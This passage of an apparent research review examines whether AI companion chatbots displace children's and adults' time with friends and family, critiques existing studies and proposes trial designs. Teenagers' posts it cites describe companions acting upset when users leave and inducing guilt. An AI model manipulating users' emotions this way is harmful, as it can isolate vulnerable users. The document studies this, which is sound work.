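Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question and found that people who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and that people who used chatbots more felt more isolated four months later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use didn't reliably predict feeling less connected. They describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

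In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that social connection is part of a person's stable self-image, which chatbot use is unlikely to reshape within months, while isolation can change faster. That is plausible, but the two results could also differ because of measurement error, since one question usually measures a feeling less precisely than several do.

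Suppose that people's true loneliness stays the same from one survey to the next and that chatbots have no effect on it. Lonely people simply use them more. Answers to the single question correlate at 0.5 between surveys and at 0.21 with chatbot use. The broader measure is less noisy, so its correlations are 0.9 and 0.28. (All these figures are invented, and higher scores mean lonelier.) A cross-lagged model would then estimate the effect of chatbot use on later loneliness as:

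Single question: (0.21 − 0.21 × 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.21²) ≈ 0.11

Broader measure: (0.28 − 0.28 × 0.9) ÷ (1 − 0.28²) ≈ 0.03

Even if chatbots had no effect on loneliness, the single question would suggest that they made people lonelier, while the broader measure would show almost no effect. As in the earlier example of shyness, chatbot use reflects what the noisy question missed. Because people also misreport their chatbot use, the same kind of error could exaggerate the effect of loneliness on use. Still, loneliness predicted later use on both measures, so there is better evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots to compensate than that chatbots make people lonelier. Neither measure shows how much time people spent with others.

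The pattern was different among younger adults in China. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, Hu (2026) followed 1,200 students aged 17 to 24 through one term. Those who felt more supported by chatbots midway through the term were less lonely eight weeks later, mainly if they also had plenty of support from people. But feeling supported by chatbots also predicted more anxiety about social interaction, which predicted more loneliness. Hu didn't measure how often students saw other people, though anxious students might avoid company. Hu also tried to analyze changes within each student, but the model didn't converge, so these results may partly reflect lasting differences between students.

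### Before and after joining a Replika forum

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared companion users with non-users to try to get closer to a causal answer. They analysed Reddit posts by 1,984 people who had written about "my Replika", from the year before and the year after each person's first post in a Replika forum. They matched these people with other Reddit users who had previously written in similar ways. One comparison group posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, another about voice assistants, and a third in forums about films or cute animals.

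Signs of loneliness and suicidal thoughts increased more in the Replika users' posts than in those of any comparison group. The share of posts that software classified as lonely rose about half a percentage point more among the Replika users.

These comparisons can't separate the effect of a companion from that of something else that happened just as a person joined. According to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, interviewees had often turned to companions during loneliness, grief or a breakup. A man who installs Replika the week after his wife leaves would probably write more about loneliness that year anyway. Joining after such an event may be less common than the interviews suggest, since Hedrih reports that Folk and Dunn found no increase in chatbot use after major life events.

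The date of a first forum post also doesn't show when someone began using Replika. Some people may have joined the forum to complain after the company removed erotic role-play, which Yuan and colleagues note distressed many users. A Replika forum also gives people a new reason to write about loneliness, even if they feel no lonelier than before.

Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, told Aalto University that "over time, people stop reaching out." The Reddit data don't establish this because they don't measure offline contact. Even the results for online contact were mixed. After joining, Replika users' posting frequency rose compared with the voice-assistant group but fell compared with the other two groups.

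Interviews with 18 adults better support Aledavood's statement. One young woman said she no longer saw the need for friends because Replika was enough for her. She had tried to put people first, but ended up alone in bed chatting with it. But another participant, whose conversations with a friend kept fizzling out, rehearsed what to say with a chatbot character who resembled the friend, and this helped him get his thoughts in order.

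Some experimental evidence supports this kind of rehearsal. The Association for Psychological Science describes a study in which Dunn and her colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who practised it with AI were more likely to then have it than those who used AI for something unrelated. This is stimulation, though of one planned conversation rather than of someone's whole social life.

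### What people use companions for

An earlier survey of 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI suggests that people's reasons for using a companion matter as well as how intensively they use it (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, 2025). Participants with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to say they used Character.AI mainly for companionship. They were also more willing to share personal information with chatbots.

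But the size of people's social networks had no reliable association with how intensively they used chatbots (0.01, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.07). If intensive use generally made people lose friends, heavier users should have had smaller networks, and this result allows for only a very small difference of that kind. Heavier users could still be spending less time with their friends, because someone can keep the same five friends and see them half as often.

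The roughly 12% who used Character.AI mainly for companionship had well-being about half a standard deviation lower than the others. The gap was larger among those who used it intensively or confided in it heavily. But across the whole sample, people who used it more intensively tended to have higher well-being. The researchers' follow-up later found the opposite.

Several things could explain the reversal. The follow-up adjusted for earlier well-being, and many contented heavy users had dropped out by then. The intensity scale may also partly measure how cheerful people are, because it includes pride in using the chatbot. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people who took such pride tended to have higher well-being. The two studies should not count as independent tests, because the same team recruited American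 Character.AI users from the same website and many people may have taken part in both.

Stanford HAI also describes a possible cycle in which people with few friends use AI companions intensively, lose more contact with others and become lonelier. People answered the earlier survey only once, so it can't show that anyone's contact fell.

Other surveys of adults don't consistently link companion use to loneliness. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users and found that usage didn't directly predict loneliness, but social network size and problematic use helped explain it. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that older people in Guangzhou who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who didn't, especially if they had few human connections. But among the users, those who were more emotionally dependent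 on AI were lonelier. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* describes a large Japanese study that linked companion use to higher well-being, most strongly among very lonely adults.

These results could mean that companions help people who have little company. But an older man might use a chatbot because a granddaughter who visits him showed him how, and her visits could be why he is less lonely.

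### When users blame AI

Xiao directly asked Chinese companion users aged 18 to 29 whether AI had replaced time with others. One of the statements Xiao gave them was that some of the time they used to spend with friends or family in person now went to chatting with AI.

A woman whose friends have moved away could truthfully agree that an AI companion now takes up time she used to spend with friends, such as Friday evenings. But those evenings were already empty because her friends had left, so the companion is compensating for their absence rather than displacing them.

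People who believed more strongly that AI had replaced human company reported seeing friends and family less often, but the correlation was only −0.19. The belief therefore accounts for less than 4% of the differences in reported contact. Some people may have been right about AI's effect on them, while others may have noticed that they were seeing less of their friends and blamed the app they were using at the time.

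This makes Xiao's main result hard to interpret. The belief that AI had replaced human company accounted for about a third of the association between companion use and loneliness, but lonely people may look harder for something to blame. The belief was most closely linked to loneliness among people who define themselves through their close relationships. They may suffer more when they lose time with others, or they may worry more about their chatbot use.

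Self-reports can also miss displacement. If a man's evening chats with an AI companion replace his calls to his brother over two years, he may never connect the two.

### Explanations still open

The most consistent finding in these studies is that adults with weaker social connections are more likely to seek company from chatbots. Folk and Dunn found this over time, and Zhang and colleagues found it in their earlier survey of Character.AI users. Gallup's survey of young people, many of them adults, also found more loneliness among those who used AI for company.

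There is much less evidence about contact itself. Only Xiao and the Character.AI follow-up reported how much people saw of others in person. Each relied on a single question that participants answered once, and the associations were small, at −0.11 and −0.17. Four explanations remain possible, and more than one could be true of the same person:

| Explanation | What supports it | What counts against it or is missing |
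|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Heavier users report less time in person; chatbot use predicted more emotional isolation | No earlier measure of time in person; chatbot use didn't predict weaker social connection |
| Compensation | Feeling less connected predicted later chatbot use | Can't explain why the French adults randomly assigned to talk to AI ate more dinners alone |
| Stimulation | Some adults rehearse conversations with AI and then have them | Heavier users report less time in person on average, not more |
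| Outside events | Grief and breakups can lead people to companions | Folk and Dunn found no increase in chatbot use after major life events |

The French trial is a good reason to doubt that compensation explains the whole pattern, but it can't show how much of the −0.17 among Character.AI users is due to displacement.

Even if researchers had measured companion users' social lives twice and found a decline, they would have needed to compare users with non-users, because people were already talking less before today's companions existed. The Association for Psychological Science reports that in recordings from 22 studies of people aged 10 to 94, the average number of words spoken per day fell by 338 each year between 2005 and 2019.

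## What has been found in children and teenagers themselves?

Children and teenagers often like chatbots, and sometimes choose them over people, but researchers have not yet shown whether this reduces their time with friends and family. The main studies of minors tested which chatbot or source of answers children prefer, or collected posts in which teenagers describe their own use. None measured how much time children spent with people, so we can't calculate a displacement ratio from them.

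### A chatbot that talks like a friend

*I am here for you* reports an experiment with 284 American children aged 11 to 15 and a parent of each. The children and parents all read two conversations in which a student told a chatbot that classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project. One chatbot talked like a friend, saying that it cared and was always there to listen. The other was polite but said that AI doesn't experience feelings, and talked about what many students go through. The conversations were almost the same length and appeared in random order. Both ended with the student planning to talk to the group the next day.

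Of the 253 children who chose one chatbot or said both were equally good, 67% preferred the friend-like one and 14% the one that was open about being a machine. Another 27 children didn't want to talk to either. Parents were more cautious, but 53% also preferred the friend-like chatbot for their child.

The children felt emotionally closer to the friend-like chatbot, rating it 3.6 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for the other. Every child read both conversations, so differences between children can't explain the gap. This is good evidence that a chatbot's style affects how close children feel to it, at least on first reading.

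The study also reports that the children found the two chatbots about equally helpful, which would mean that companies could make chatbots less friend-like without making them less useful. But the average helpfulness ratings were 4.29 for the friend-like chatbot and 3.88 for the other. That gap is larger than the one for trust, which was reported as statistically significant, and we calculate that a simple comparison of the two averages would show that the helpfulness gap is significant too. The study's own test adjusted for characteristics such as age, which may be why it missed the difference.

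Parents rated family relationships about half a standard deviation worse for children who preferred the friend-like chatbot than for those who preferred the open one. They also rated peer relationships worse for children who preferred the friend-like chatbot than for those who liked both equally, but not reliably worse than for those who preferred the open one. Children who preferred the friend-like chatbot reported more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the open one.

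These results fit compensation, since a child who gets on badly with their parents might well want a chatbot that says it cares. But companion apps could instead have affected the children's relationships, because 58% of the children had already used one. The link with family relationships remained when the researchers adjusted for whether a child had ever used such an app, but that adjustment doesn't distinguish a child who tried Replika once from one who talks to it every night. Only about 35 children preferred the open chatbot, so comparisons with them are imprecise.

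The study cites similar evidence from Denmark, where high-school students who had supportive conversations with chatbots were lonelier than non-users and felt less supported by other people. This evidence also doesn't show whether the chatbot use or the loneliness and lack of support came first.

The American children never talked to either chatbot, and their preference might not last. In Kirk and colleagues' trial with adults, warmer chatbots were more engaging at first, but most of that advantage disappeared within a month.

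### What teenagers post about their companions

Teenagers' posts describe months of real use, which a short experiment can't cover. But researchers see only what teenagers chose to write, and they study only a selection of those posts.

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, searched 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities for terms related to overreliance. They gave extra weight to combinations such as attachment with social problems, and kept about 1% of the posts. They then used a language model to pick out posts that seemed to be by 13- to 17-year-olds, based on clues such as a stated age or a mention of teachers, but did not verify anyone's age. The model also extracted passages, with priority for subjects such as dependence, loneliness and the replacement of human support. This produced 17,053 passages from 3,930 posts.

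They placed 844 of these posts in a group about emotional dependence and its effects on relationships, well-being and the sense of reality. That is 21% of the posts they analysed, but only 0.09% of the posts they started with. Neither figure measures how common such dependence is among teenagers. The first is high because the researchers were looking for these posts, and the second is a share of a total that includes posts by adults and posts about other things. A teenager who has lost touch with friends may also never write about it on Reddit.

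The posts are more useful for showing how displacement might happen. One person described using a companion almost every day while giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing that it wasn't real. Some companions acted upset when users said they would be away. Such guilt could reduce a teenager's contact with people by more than the time spent chatting. Research on television offers little guidance about this effect because viewers don't feel guilty about leaving a television.

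One user also wrote that the chatbot provided most of what they wanted, and that this had made it harder for real people to meet their expectations. Some critics predict this change in expectations, though the user may have been disappointed in people before using a chatbot.

Other posts describe benefits. One user practised romantic conversations with a Character.AI character and then had the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. Another found it less awkward to try out different pronouns with a chatbot than with a person. Some users approached painful experiences through fiction, and some valued getting support without waiting for an appointment. The story about the crush is a clear example of stimulation because it includes what happened after the practice, though the user might have spoken up anyway.

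In *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026) studied the official Character.AI community on Discord, a chat platform. They analysed 4,172 introductions, plus 148 posts by people who said they were under 18. They collected these between December 2024 and March 2025, before Character.AI banned open-ended chat for minors. Half of the introductions gave an age between 13 and 17. A third gave no age, and of those that gave one, 74% gave an age in that range.

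Much of what these young people described was play. One 14-year-old created a group of travelling actors, and another teenager used a character to work out a story that filled three books. Many changed characters as their favourite shows and games changed, instead of keeping one companion. By the principle of functional equivalence, we would expect this use to take time mainly from fan fiction, games and television. It could still take time from friends if a teenager used to make up these stories with them.

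Some of the play also involved friends. A 17-year-old said a friend had made a chatbot of herself and wanted him to talk to it, and others asked for group chats with both their friends and their favourite characters.

Young users also made "comfort bots" to help with break-ups, periods and exam nerves. One wrote that a character had comforted them and told them to talk to their friend at school, but didn't say whether they did. The companion may have led to that conversation, or it may have comforted them enough that they didn't bother having it.

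Blake and colleagues deliberately studied very engaged users, who had joined a community to talk about Character.AI with other people. Many of the posts came from channels for feedback and feature requests, where a boy asking for characters with better memories would have little reason to mention that he had dropped his friends. The study therefore can't show how many young users have lost contact with people, or how many have been helped.

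Company figures for the average user's time on Character.AI range from 75 minutes to about two hours a day. These averages include adults, so they may not be accurate for teenagers.

### A parent or ChatGPT?

Younger children will readily turn to a chatbot even when a parent is available. Kim Astor, Gustaf Gredebäck and two colleagues tested this at Uppsala University in Sweden with 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds, according to SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026). Each child talked freely with ChatGPT's voice mode for about five minutes, then received 21 questions. The child had to get each answer from either ChatGPT on an iPad or their own parent, who was waiting in another room and answered by smartphone.

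The researchers scored the choices from −7 (always the parent) to 7 (always ChatGPT). We have converted the average scores into the share of questions that went to ChatGPT:

| Type of question | Example | Six-year-olds | Eight-year-olds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | How far away is the moon? | 66% | 65% |
| Other people | What does it mean if someone looks at you a lot but says nothing? | 70% | 70% |
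| The child's own life | What was my first word? | 31% | 20% |

The children didn't save questions about other people for a parent. They chose ChatGPT slightly more often for those questions than for factual ones, but the difference was small enough to be chance. One child said, "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me."

Of the 35 eight-year-olds, 94% said ChatGPT could make mistakes, but only one said their parent knew more than it did.

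Children liked getting information from devices before today's chatbots existed. In *Children prefer to learn from smart devices* (2021), Wojcik, Prasad and colleagues let 30 five- and six-year-olds choose between an Amazon Echo and a person as a source of information about obscure animals. The children preferred the device but didn't trust it more. *Children's Trust in Technology* (2026), from the Joan Ganz Cooney Center, reports that by age seven, children say they would rather get facts from a smart device than from a parent, teacher or friend. The Uppsala experiment adds the child's own parent and questions about people.

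Even so, the experiment shows only what children prefer when they must choose. In the laboratory, the children didn't come up with the questions themselves, and both sources of answers were equally easy to reach. At home, a mother is often in the same room, but in the experiment she was another voice on a device. Children at home can also ask both or keep the question to themselves. ChatGPT's novelty may also have appealed to the children, since they had just spent time getting to know it.

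Children may choose to ask a chatbot far more often than doing so replaces a conversation with someone else. Suppose an eight-year-old asks a chatbot ten questions about other people in a week. Without it, she would have asked her father three of them and kept the other seven to herself, so she loses three exchanges with him. If one of the chatbot's answers puzzles her and she asks him about it, the net loss is two. We can't work out any of these numbers from the Uppsala children's choices.

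Those lost exchanges may still matter more than their length suggests. If a girl asks her father about a boy who keeps staring at her, he might know that the boy has just moved to the school and has no friends, which ChatGPT could take into account only if she mentioned it.

### Toys and chatbots in the family

Researchers would have to watch what families do with a talking toy at home to see whether it takes time from parents and siblings. Brookings' *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* includes a small example, one author's description of two children, aged five and six, playing with an AI-enabled stuffed toy. They named it Gremmy, put it to bed beside their other stuffed animals and returned to it throughout the day.

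When the battery ran low, the toy told the five-year-old to find a charger, and he started searching the house. It could easily have involved an adult by suggesting he ask one, but it didn't. Days later, though, the other child mentioned something Gremmy had taught her, so the toy also gave her something to talk about. Displacement and stimulation could therefore both occur in the same family, and one anecdote can't show which is more common.

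Some children may lose interest in AI toys before spending much time with them. The University of Washington's *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) describes eight children who tried AI toys on campus. They began by asking the toys questions, such as what their names were, but after the toys failed to communicate properly, the children called them "ugly" and "evil" and joked about throwing them in the ocean. Better toys might hold their attention longer.

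Whether a parent joins in could matter as much as how long a child uses a chatbot, as it does with video games. In *Young Children's Anthropomorphism of an AI Chatbot*, Kim and colleagues had 23 children aged five and six make up stories with a chatbot, with a parent, and with both together. They studied how human the chatbot seemed to the children and how that perception related to the children's behaviour and brain activity. A father who sits with his daughter while she tells a chatbot a story may talk with her less than he would over a picture book, but more than if she used the chatbot alone.

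Parents may not know how much their children use AI. The University of Oulu held a workshop in Finland with children aged 10 to 12, many of whom called AI a friend. Before the workshop, only one parent thought their child had any experience with AI. A study that relies on parents' reports could therefore miss much of children's use.

### The argument about "relational displacement"

Thao Ha and her colleagues at Arizona State University argue that AI may deprive teenagers of practice at relationships. They published their argument as a commentary in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health*, and two of the co-authors are high-school students, according to ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows*. The commentary uses "relational displacement" for the substitution of AI interactions for conversations with people. The argument depends on four premises, each of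 which needs different evidence:

| Premise | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Teenagers take conversations to AI that they would otherwise have had with people | How often comparable teenagers talk to people with and without AI |
| Those conversations include difficult ones that would have taught them something | Whom they would have talked to, and about what |
| They don't get enough practice elsewhere | Changes in their social skills, judged by more than their own reports |
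| Weaker skills leave them more prone to depression, anxiety and loneliness | Long-term follow-up that separates poor skills from other causes of distress |

The commentary supports its first two premises with examples from teenagers. Some had seen peers ask a chatbot for validation after an argument with a partner, or use AI for homework instead of contacting classmates. These examples make the premises plausible, but they don't show how often these peers would otherwise have talked to somebody. Using AI for homework isn't companion use, though it could still take away one of a shy boy's few reasons to message a classmate.

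Even when AI replaces a conversation, a child may lose little social practice. Suppose a girl asks a chatbot about quarrels with her boyfriend eight times in a month. On four of those occasions she would otherwise have talked to a person, twice to her boyfriend and twice to a sister who always takes her side. Perhaps only the two conversations with her boyfriend would have taught her how to settle a disagreement.

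The commentary's second concern is that teenagers will come to expect constant validation and instant replies from friends and partners. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments offer some support, since adults who used an agreeable chatbot for three weeks became less satisfied with their real interactions. We don't yet know whether teenagers would react the same way, or whether the effect would last.

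Other experts make similar arguments. Stanford Medicine (2025) describes relationships with chatbots as "frictionless" and warns that teenagers might use them to avoid social challenges and become more isolated. The American Institute for Boys and Men (2025) argues that AI companions might displace practice at real relationships, and wants companies to prove that companions are suitable for young people before offering them widely.

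However, some teenagers seek out conflict with chatbots rather than constant validation. Young Character.AI users in Blake and colleagues' study created bullies, manipulative childhood friends and, in one case, a trio of "fake friends" who left the user out. But a girl who tires of her fake friends can close the app or rewrite the characters, whereas after a row with a real friend she has to see that friend in class the next morning. Practice with a hostile character may therefore teach her what to say in an argument but not how to deal with the consequences.

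### When human support is scarce

The case for companions is strongest for children who have no one else to talk to. Internet Matters (2025), a British online safety organisation, found that 12% of children who used AI chatbots said they talked to them because they had no one else to speak with. If that is true, these children's chatbot conversations do not replace conversations with people. Scientific American's *Teens Are Flocking to AI Chatbots. Is this Healthy?* says that companions can keep teenagers company when they are isolated, marginalised or struggling to make friends, and may help them practise social skills.

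Ha and her colleagues accept part of this case. They say AI may offer accessible guidance to teenagers who are disabled or LGBTQIA+, live in rural areas, or have little access to counselling. A teenager with loving parents could still have nobody to ask about one particular problem. For example, a gay boy who isn't ready to come out may talk to his mother about everything except being gay.

This argument also rests on premises that need evidence. A child who says she has no one to talk to may have overlooked an aunt or a school counsellor, or may have stopped confiding in people after she started using a chatbot. Even if she had nobody to begin with, the comfort of an AI companion could make her less inclined to look for someone. Her displacement ratio might be zero in the first month and rise a year later, when she turns down an invitation she would once have accepted.

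The other 88% of child chatbot users didn't give this reason. For them, a companion could add to human support or replace it. Bickham and colleagues found that most teenagers who sought a chatbot's advice also asked a parent or guardian, but this doesn't show which is happening.

Restricting companions could therefore harm some children while helping others. One person in Namvarpour and colleagues' collection wrote that an app had helped them manage their mental health until an age restriction blocked their access. To judge such a restriction, researchers would need to know what happened to users afterwards, including whether they found other support.

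Some studies now under way may provide better evidence. Researchers at the Australian National University are talking to children aged 9 to 12 about how chatbots affect their well-being and friendships, according to ANU Reporter's *We need to chat to our kids about AI chatbots*. Ha is recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners for an 18-month study that will use data from their phones. This could show how digital interactions affect teenagers' existing relationships. But because every participant will have a partner, the study will provide much less evidence about teenagers who turn to an AI companion because they have nobody.

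## Which studies could show that companions take time from friends and family?

The most practical test would be a trial with teenagers who already use AI companions. Researchers would help a randomly chosen half cut down, and record how much time both groups spend with friends and family. Nobody appears to have published such a trial with minors. Character.AI created a natural experiment when it ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025, but nobody seems to have published an evaluation of how the change affected their time with other people.

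### Getting a fair comparison

The most direct study would randomise access to a companion. Researchers would recruit 14-year-olds who want a companion and don't have one, give one to half of them straight away, and ask the others to wait six months. If the children with a companion then saw less of their friends than those still waiting, the companion would be the likely cause. Weis and Cerankosky used this design with PlayStations. It would be harder with companions, because children on the waiting list could download a free one themselves. Kraut's team abandoned its experiment with free internet service for much the same reason.

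In a randomised withdrawal trial, all the participants already use a companion, and researchers ask a random half of them to stop. This is the easiest way to study heavy users, who are too rare to appear in large numbers in an access trial. But the trial can only detect lost time with friends and family if that time returns when children stop using the companion, and the South African study of television suggests that some of it doesn't.

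An encouragement design asks less of families. Meta announced parental controls that let parents block their children from chatting with AI characters, as Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reports. Researchers could send a short guide to these controls to randomly chosen parents. Suppose children whose parents got the guide then spent an average of 4 minutes a day more with people than the other children did, and the guide had reduced companion use in 40% of families. If it made no difference to the rest, the children in that 40% gained:

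4 ÷ 0.4 = 10 minutes a day

The calculation assumes that the guide affects time with people only by reducing companion use. If the guide also suggests a family board game on Fridays, the extra minutes with people could come from the game. The result applies only to families who act on a guide, and those families may not include many of the heaviest users.

All these trials can miss the group effect, in which a child loses company because her friends are busy with their own companions. To detect it, researchers could randomly assign whole classes to have all, half or none of their regular users asked to stop. They could then compare pupils who carry on as usual in the classes where half were asked with users in the classes where nobody was. If the first group sees more of their friends, their classmates' use must have been reducing that time. Friendship groups would be a better unit than classes,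 but they overlap and can span schools.

| Design | What it can identify | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised access | What children lose when they start | Giving companions to minors | Waiting children get a companion anyway |
| Randomised withdrawal | What regular users get back when they stop | Support for attached users | Lost time doesn't return, or users switch to another chatbot |
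| Encouragement | The effect on those who respond to a push | Very large samples | The push changes family life in other ways |
| Whole classes or friendship groups | Individual and group effects together | Many schools | Friends outside the group carry on |
| Natural experiment | The effect of a real rule on those it reaches | Cheap if good data already exist | Something else changes at the same time |

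### Character.AI's cut-off at 18

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that under-18s would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit over the following weeks, Nolan reports. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the change affected about 10% of the app's 20 million users.

The rule separated people who were otherwise very similar. Somebody who turned 18 on 20 November could go on chatting, while a classmate born a fortnight later could not. Researchers could compare users within six months of their eighteenth birthday on either side, before and after the rule. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

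| Daily minutes | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With companions, just under 18 | 60 | 25 | −35 |
| With companions, just over 18 | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| With friends and family, just under 18 | 150 | 154 | +4 |
| With friends and family, just over 18 | 140 | 136 | −4 |

The older users show how the younger users' time would probably have changed without the rule, perhaps because of exams or cold evenings. Compared with them, the younger users cut their companion time by 30 minutes and gained 8 minutes with people, so the displacement ratio is 8 ÷ 30, or about 0.27. This method, called difference-in-differences, requires that both groups would have changed by the same amount if Character.AI hadn't changed its rules, but they don't have to start out equal.

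The "before" figures would have to come from September or early October, because the two-hour limit was already in force by November. Researchers would also need to know who had been using the app. If only 5% of 17-year-olds used it and each gained 8 minutes, the average for all 17-year-olds would rise by 0.4 minutes, which is too little for any ordinary time-use survey to detect.

False ages are a serious problem. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), an account of a court notice from state attorneys general, reports that Character.AI's records showed 21.6 million American accounts by March 2025, 2.1 million of them with a declared age under 18. The states argue that the company probably recorded many minors as adults. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that children could still reach open-ended chat after the cut-off by entering a fake birthdate.

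A researcher who sorted users by declared age would therefore count a 16-year-old who lied about his age as an adult. That boy kept his access, but he may also be keener on the app than a boy who accepted the ban. It would be better to take true birthdates from school records and treat the ban as an encouragement to stop using the app, since it cut use for only some minors. This would make the comparison fair again, but it would require a much larger sample.

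Some teenagers will have moved to other chatbots. If a girl replaced 40 minutes of Character.AI with 40 minutes of ChatGPT role-play, she would have no extra time for friends or family, but that wouldn't show that companions had never taken time from them. Minors could also still use Stories, a Character.AI feature where they set up scenes between characters. Researchers would have to measure all companion use, not just open-ended chat on one app.

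Around 18, people also finish school, get jobs and leave home, all of which affect how much they see their parents. Comparing 17- and 18-year-olds in the same school year would help, as would repeating the comparison for autumn 2024, when there was no rule. If the younger group had also gained 3 minutes relative to the older one that year, the estimate above would fall from 8 minutes to 5, and the ratio to 0.17. The younger users also regain access when they turn 18. If their birthdays are spread evenly over six months, half of them will have it back after three months, which leaves little time for a lapsed friendship to recover.

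Another reason the older users are an imperfect comparison is that changes to the app may have driven some of them away. 404 Media's *Lobotomized Character.ai Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* reports that the app replaced several models that users liked, and added many advertisements, new filters and intrusive age checks. Any resulting fall in adults' companion use would shrink the gap between the groups.

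The records that could support such a study may soon be unavailable. Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that the platform's buyer would not receive under-18s' accounts or data. It expects the sale to close around 31 December, if the court approves. A researcher would need only the dates and minutes of each minor's use, not the chat histories, which the states warn can identify a user even without a name.

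The new owner could also create a second natural experiment. The states point out that the restriction is voluntary and a purchaser could reverse it. If 17-year-olds regained open-ended chat on a known date, researchers already collecting diaries could see whether time with friends and family fell as use rose. That would be more informative than the original cut-off if time lost to companions doesn't readily come back when use stops.

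### Other age rules

OpenAI began rolling out a stricter ChatGPT mode for teenagers on 18 August 2026 and said it would try to enrol all young users automatically (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*). Its system also moves registered users to a teen account if it detects that they are under 18 (Koh, 2026, *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors*). If the system gives each user a score, OpenAI could compare users just above and below the threshold, some of whom would be 18-year-olds it had mistaken for 17-year-olds more or less by chance. But the new mode mainly filters harmful content, so it may change what teenagers talk about without changing how long they talk.

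State laws in America that take effect at different times could be more useful, because researchers could compare 15-year-olds in a state whose law had taken effect with 15-year-olds in a state whose law had not yet done so. Legislators had introduced nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety by August 2026, according to Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. Ambrose fears that companies would find a patchwork of rules hard to follow. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (JCOTS, 2026), from a Virginia legislative commission on technology, reviews what other states have passed and could help researchers start looking for suitable laws.

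Most bills never become law, and a law that only requires a chatbot to remind users that it is a machine may hardly change how they spend their time. Companies might also apply the strictest state's rule everywhere, which would leave researchers no unaffected state for comparison.

Rules can also overlap. In Australia, the regulator eSafety gives the same 25 November date for Character.AI's cut-off, and the social media age limit took effect about two weeks later. A study of Australian 15-year-olds couldn't easily separate the effects of the two, but one comparing 17- and 18-year-olds could, since the social media limit applied to neither age.

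### Recording time with people

The main outcome should be minutes with friends and family, taken from diaries in which children record who was with them. Children can fill these in reasonably well. In the British and American surveys that Mullan and Hofferth used, only 107 of 3,852 diary days had more than four hours missing. A new diary should have separate categories for time with friends in person, with friends online and with a chatbot. Otherwise, a child who thinks of the chatbot as a friend could tick "with a friend" for an evening spent alone with it.

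Experience sampling, which prompts children during the day to report who they are with, would catch short conversations that a diary leaves out, but missed prompts can distort the results. Suppose a girl answers 40 prompts in a week and is with people at 12 of them, or 30%. If she missed another 10 because she was busy with friends, the true figure is 22 out of 50, or 44%. Researchers could reduce this error by letting her report later who she was with when the prompt arrived.

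Phone logs should cover every chatbot, so that researchers can see when children switch from one to another. But it is difficult to get families to provide several kinds of data. *Beyond Screen Time* (Barr, Kirkorian and colleagues, 2020) combined a questionnaire, a time-use diary and a tracking app in a study of American children under six. Of 914 families, 68% provided the questionnaire and diary without the app, and only 9% provided all three. Refusal may not explain most of the missing app data, because only some sites asked for the app and it ran only on Android phones. A trial should still plan for families who will keep a diary but won't install a tracking app.

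Studies can't rely on parents' reports alone, because *What Parents Can See* found that parents and teenagers describe companion use differently. Some of the teenagers worried that their chat logs might become public, so those who confide most in a companion may be the least willing to share their logs. An app that records only minutes of use would reveal less about them.

For younger children, especially those with talking toys, researchers could record family talk. LENA, the system that Brushe's team used, counts a conversational turn when a child and an adult speak within five seconds of each other, according to *From data to discovery* (Laudańska, Caunt and colleagues, 2025). That definition omits talk with brothers and sisters. The software also sorts sound into categories such as adult speech, other children and television, which weren't designed for talking toys. If the software counted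 a toy's voice as an adult's, a child who talked to the toy instead of her father would appear to have lost no conversation with adults, so researchers would first need to test it on recordings of the toy. The studies that Laudańska and colleagues reviewed mostly covered children under five, and a fourteen-year-old is unlikely to wear a recorder.

Friends' reports are a useful check on what teenagers say about themselves. A teenager who knows she is supposed to be cutting down on companion use may exaggerate how much she now sees of others. Two friends who haven't been told which group she is in have less reason to exaggerate. Researchers could ask each of them how often they met her last week and whether she came to them when something went wrong. The second question would also help detect functional displacement. Researchers would need consent from the friends and usually from their parents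 too.

### How many children?

Suppose children's daily time with people has a standard deviation of 90 minutes, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 10 minutes. If they randomise children individually, use one diary day from each and find that everybody does as asked, the number they need in each group is:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 90² ÷ 10² ≈ 1,270

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Because the effect is squared, detecting a loss half as big takes four times as many children.

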